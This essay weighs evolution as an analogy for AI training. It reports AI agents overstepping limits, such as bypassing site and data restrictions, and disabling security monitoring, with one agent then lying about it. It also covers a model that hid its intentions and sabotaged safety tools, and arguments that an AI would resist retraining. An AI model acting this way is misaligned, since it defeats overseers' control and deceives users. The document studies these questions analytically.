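In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a pessimist called Doomimir argues with an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but thinks the differences don't affect the lessons he draws. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, yet people plan their lives around love, food and fun. He concludes that it can't be a general rule that optimizing for something produces a mind that wants it.

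He is right about that lesson, because one counterexample refutes a general rule. To defend the rule for AI, a critic would need a difference that guarantees success in training, and none of the four does. Even an exact gradient can't distinguish two motives that earn the same score.

Simplicia agrees that the rule is false. But Doomimir also predicts that history will repeat itself, and that the first superintelligence will have goals unlike anything its makers trained for. The differences matter to this prediction, as one of his own examples shows. Suppose a search finds the shortest program that does modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) correctly for numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros). Doomimir expects that program to work on larger numbers too, but he says this depends on the training examples, the test cases and the optimizer. If the optimizer matters there,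 he can't dismiss a change of optimizer when he predicts what an AI will want.

### The same conclusion without evolution

The first conclusion doesn't depend on evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from early 2026, restates it in general terms, saying that adjusting a very large system until its loss is low doesn't reveal how the system achieves that loss, so its behaviour outside the training distribution remains uncertain until somebody studies it. In this version, human evolution is one example among several.

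*IABIED Book Review*, a 2026 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a program to play a game called CoinRun. They always placed the coin at the end of the level, so "go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to the round thing" all earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Placing the coin at random during training helps a program learn to go to the coin, so developers can fix this kind of mistake if they think of it.

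IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a more worrying case from a paper Anthropic published in November 2025. An experimental model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to.

Two arguments about what an AI with the wrong goal would do next also don't depend on evolution. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources and survival whatever the goal. The other is that the AI would have a reason to avoid retraining, because a version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve its current goal. The review compares such an AI to people who would refuse a treatment that made them care only about inclusive fitness.

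Both arguments assume that the AI has lasting goals and plans ahead, which critics can dispute. The arguments also apply to goals people would welcome, since an AI whose goal was to cure disease would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist retraining.

### From "can" to "probably will"

One case gives only modest support to the second conclusion. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases, is:

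probability = (times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

If humans are the only case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 that selecting for X produces a mind that doesn't want X. If dogs bred for friendliness count as a second case, one that went well, the estimate falls to 1/2. The rule treats all cases as equally relevant, and the two sides disagree about whether they are. But even someone who accepts humans as a perfect comparison can't get near certainty from this one example.

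Doomimir adds cases in which selective breeding had unintended results. When researchers selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of insects that bred less. When they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia replies that these results would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought carefully about what the selection rewarded, since a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them. This is a fair answer for hens, but AI developers have to foresee such loopholes in far more complicated tasks.

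Simplicia also argues that training constrains the result much more tightly than evolution did. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, so many different drives could have evolved, and accidents of the ancestral environment determined which ones did. Developers can specify the output they want for billions of inputs. Doomimir points out that they then apply RL, which gives much sparser guidance. Simplicia answers that RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

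The size of that protection depends on what the pretrained model already does. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Suppose also that training subtracts 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have shifted. The best trade-off then multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000:

| Rewarded answer | Probability before RL | Probability after RL |
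|---|---|---|
| A bizarre exploit | 1 in a million | About 2 percent |
| Flattery | 1 in 10 | Over 99.9 percent |

The penalty protects well against behaviour that is alien to human text, such as pursuing incomprehensible goals, but hardly at all against common human faults such as flattery.

Some pessimists reach the second conclusion by counting instead. Far more possible goals are bad for people than good, so they expect a trained system to end up with a bad one. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, large neural networks couldn't generalize. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all are useless between and beyond those points, yet training usually produces a good one. Training doesn't pick at random, so counting the possibilities doesn't give their probabilities. This defeats the counting argument, but it doesn't establish that training tends to produce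 the goals developers intend.

### What natural selection selected for

The usual argument from evolution assumes that humans were optimized for inclusive fitness. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) rejects this premise, using moths as an example.

A breeder who likes light moths has 100 of them, and 60 percent of the relevant gene copies are the light version. He breeds all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each passes on 100 gene copies, then:

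- the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45
- the dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

The light version now makes up 67.5 percent of the copies. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured it. It would be odd to say he was selecting for fitness, because whatever he chose would have had the higher fitness. Sotala argues that the same holds when birds do the selecting. In sooty English cities birds caught more of the light moths, and when the air got cleaner they caught more of the dark ones.

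On this view, natural selection had no single target, and it sometimes even reverses direction. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then a waste too, and once no bacteria have it, making the toxin gives an advantage again.

Sotala concludes that we should compare what humans want with the particular traits that selection favoured, such as caring for children, enjoying sex and seeking status. Humans still want these things, and an AI trained toward one constant target might keep its goal even more reliably.

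A commenter objects that the moth example reverses cause and effect, because the breeder's taste came first and led to the light moths' higher fitness. In the wild, dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, so reproduction is closer to the real target than any colour is. This seems to describe correctly what the changing traits had in common, but it doesn't fully justify the premise, since no ancestral human faced selection for wanting reproduction in the abstract.

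The contrast between a moving target and a fixed one is also less clear than Sotala suggests. In self-play, a tactic that beats early opponents stops working once they learn to counter it. Sotala answers that the Go program AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria faced opposite pressures at different times. But even a constant reward can reinforce the wrong behavior if the grader misjudges it.

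In the discussion of his essay, Sotala accepts the weak claim that a drive can persist after it stops serving its original purpose, so an AI's behaviour may depart from its developers' intentions by some unknown amount. He rejects the strong claim that human history shows the departure will be catastrophic by default. His critic thinks the weak claim is worrying enough, because abstract drives can suddenly produce very different actions. Curiosity, compassion and fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently.

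That example supports both the critic and Sotala. New abilities changed human behaviour enormously, as the critic says, but people from any period would have understood the motive, as Sotala says. So a large change in behaviour is not by itself a sign that a mind has bad goals. The outcome depends on which drives the mind had before it gained the new abilities.

### Whether humans missed the target

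The second conclusion also needs humans to be a clear case of failure, and the critics dispute this as well.

Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things, so contraception didn't break a simple link between sex and children. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children. In a study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. But most people still want children. In a 2022 survey, 22 percent of respondents neither had nor wanted any.

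The writer Gwern replies that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. He also points out that some sperm donors have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, yet hardly any men who learn this become donors. The usual answer is that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. This explains the men's indifference, but it also implies that they don't want reproduction as such.

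*The Evolution Argument Sucks* claims that selection acts on genes as units that pass on traits, not on DNA molecules for their own sake. An organism gains nothing by filling its cells with spare copies of its genome. Most people want a future with many people like themselves, so by this standard they are partly aligned with evolution. The essay also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left less time for the activities that led to industry and a population explosion, though this seems hard to test.

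The choice of standard also affects predictions about the future. Doomimir expects that people who could move their minds onto computers would abandon DNA, breaking the last link with fitness. But if the standard is passing on traits, those people might still be preserving what selection favoured, just in a new medium.

Another commenter on Sotala's essay measures success by the total effect and points to the enormous growth of the human population. On this measure, the benefit to a creator is the distance an agent moves the world multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the agent's direction and the creator's. With an angle of 60 degrees and a distance of 100, the creator gains 50, but the agent also moves the world about 87 units sideways. The creator should be pleased if those sideways changes are harmless, but the gain may be worthless if they use up something the creator needs.

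Humans are a success if judged by population, but a failure if judged by how many children each person could have. For AI, the useful question is whether people would survive and do well if a powerful system cared about them only as much as humans care about reproduction. Human history can't settle that question, because natural selection has no interests that human choices could harm.

### What else the comparison predicts

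A good model of a process should predict more than the one conclusion its supporters want, so sceptics ask what else the comparison with evolution reveals about neural networks. It doesn't explain, for instance, why engineers should prefer one version of the Adam optimizer to another. Ideas about the brain helped inspire network designs for recognising images and methods of learning from stored experience, but sceptics know of no similar contribution from evolution.

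Defenders answer with a list of parallels:

| In evolution | In training |
|---|---|
| A species adapts closely to one niche and does badly elsewhere | A model overfits its training data |
| Structures that a new environment makes useless disappear | A model forgets an old task while learning a new one |
| Mutation rates can be too high or too low | So can learning rates |
| Bacteria pay a price for antibiotic resistance when no antibiotic is present | Training against hostile inputs often lowers ordinary performance |

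The sceptics object that people noticed these parallels after they knew the results, and that some are loose. For example, engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, while evolution has no such schedule. A defender replies that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so an attentive biologist might have predicted the schedule. This reply would be more convincing if somebody had made that prediction beforehand.

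The list shows that the comparison has some content, and it fits the mathematical results, since both processes improve a system through local changes. But every item concerns how well a system performs rather than what it will want, so the list gives little support to the second conclusion and almost none to the third.

### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the comparison is now out of date, even if it was once reasonable, because researchers can observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations, which is a much better guide. The essay draws an analogy with predicting war casualties. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for predicting the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because even poor evidence about that war is far more informative.

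How far direct evidence outweighs the comparison with evolution depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the model has the right goal than if it has the wrong one, or the reverse. Suppose we estimate from the comparison that the odds are 2 to 1 that a model has the wrong goal. Ten independent test results, each twice as likely if the goal is right, would change the odds to 1 to 512. If a model with the wrong goal were just as likely to produce each result, the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

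Reports from October 2026 provide direct evidence that is less reassuring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. In most cases the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and thought clearer instructions might have prevented some failures. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

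OpenAI described two similar incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent was told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and later treated that instruction as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring tool to make a program match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. OpenAI said this behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

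These cases support the first conclusion. Training that rewards finished tasks can produce an agent that keeps going where its developers would want it to stop. Finishing the task seems to have become a proxy for doing what the user wants, although the companies haven't established the motive. The cases give little support to the idea that AI has inherited a primate's drive for dominance. In September, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude took real offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never coordinated with other agents or hid their actions. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation wasn't a simulation.

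Knowing what the agents' training rewarded would have been more useful for predicting this behaviour than knowing about human evolution, so the argument from direct evidence succeeds on this point. But we can't tell from the reports how common such behaviour is, because they describe selected incidents and don't give the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that we can learn little about far more capable models from current ones. They compare AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch. As in the King Lear problem, a model may behave well now because it has no better options.

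This seriously limits the evidence from bad behaviour as well as good. Anyone who dismisses a model's helpfulness because the model is too weak to matter can't treat its misconduct as a reliable preview of superintelligence. The comparison with evolution has an advantage here, because humans did gain powers far beyond those of their ancestors. But humans are a single case, and the structural differences between natural selection and gradient descent still apply. Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by checking whether a fault such as over-persistence grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

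### The same differences on both sides

Optimists and pessimists often cite the same structural difference and mention only the traits that suit their case. A commenter on Sotala's essay says that every difference between machine learning and evolution will make alignment easier. Each one can also remove a source of traits that people want:

| Difference | As a reassurance | As a warning |
|---|---|---|
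| Training has no population of rivals and relatives | No contests for mates produce a drive for dominance | No kin or lasting allies produce loyalty |
| Training sets a model's parameters directly | Developers can shape its motives in detail | The model lacks the inborn social rewards that guide a child's learning |
| Training has no genomic bottleneck | A model can learn to value an abstract idea such as honesty | It has room for detailed rules about when to lie |
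| Training assigns credit to each parameter | It can remove needless aggression precisely | It can remove honesty just as precisely where a grader rewards lying |

A simple way to test an argument from evolution is to apply the same reasoning to another trait. For example, "AI never competed for mates, so it won't crave dominance" becomes "AI never depended on allies, so it won't be loyal." Someone who finds the first convincing needs a reason to reject the second. One possible reason is that developers reward kindness and penalise aggression, as MacAskill points out. But that reason concerns what developers train for, and it would apply equally if they used evolution strategies instead of gradient descent.

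The same test applies to pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently expect AI to develop unintended desires but not human kindness if training reproduces the cause of unintended desires but not the causes of kindness. But then they can't cite human ambition as evidence that AI will want power for its own sake unless they show that training also reproduces the causes of ambition.
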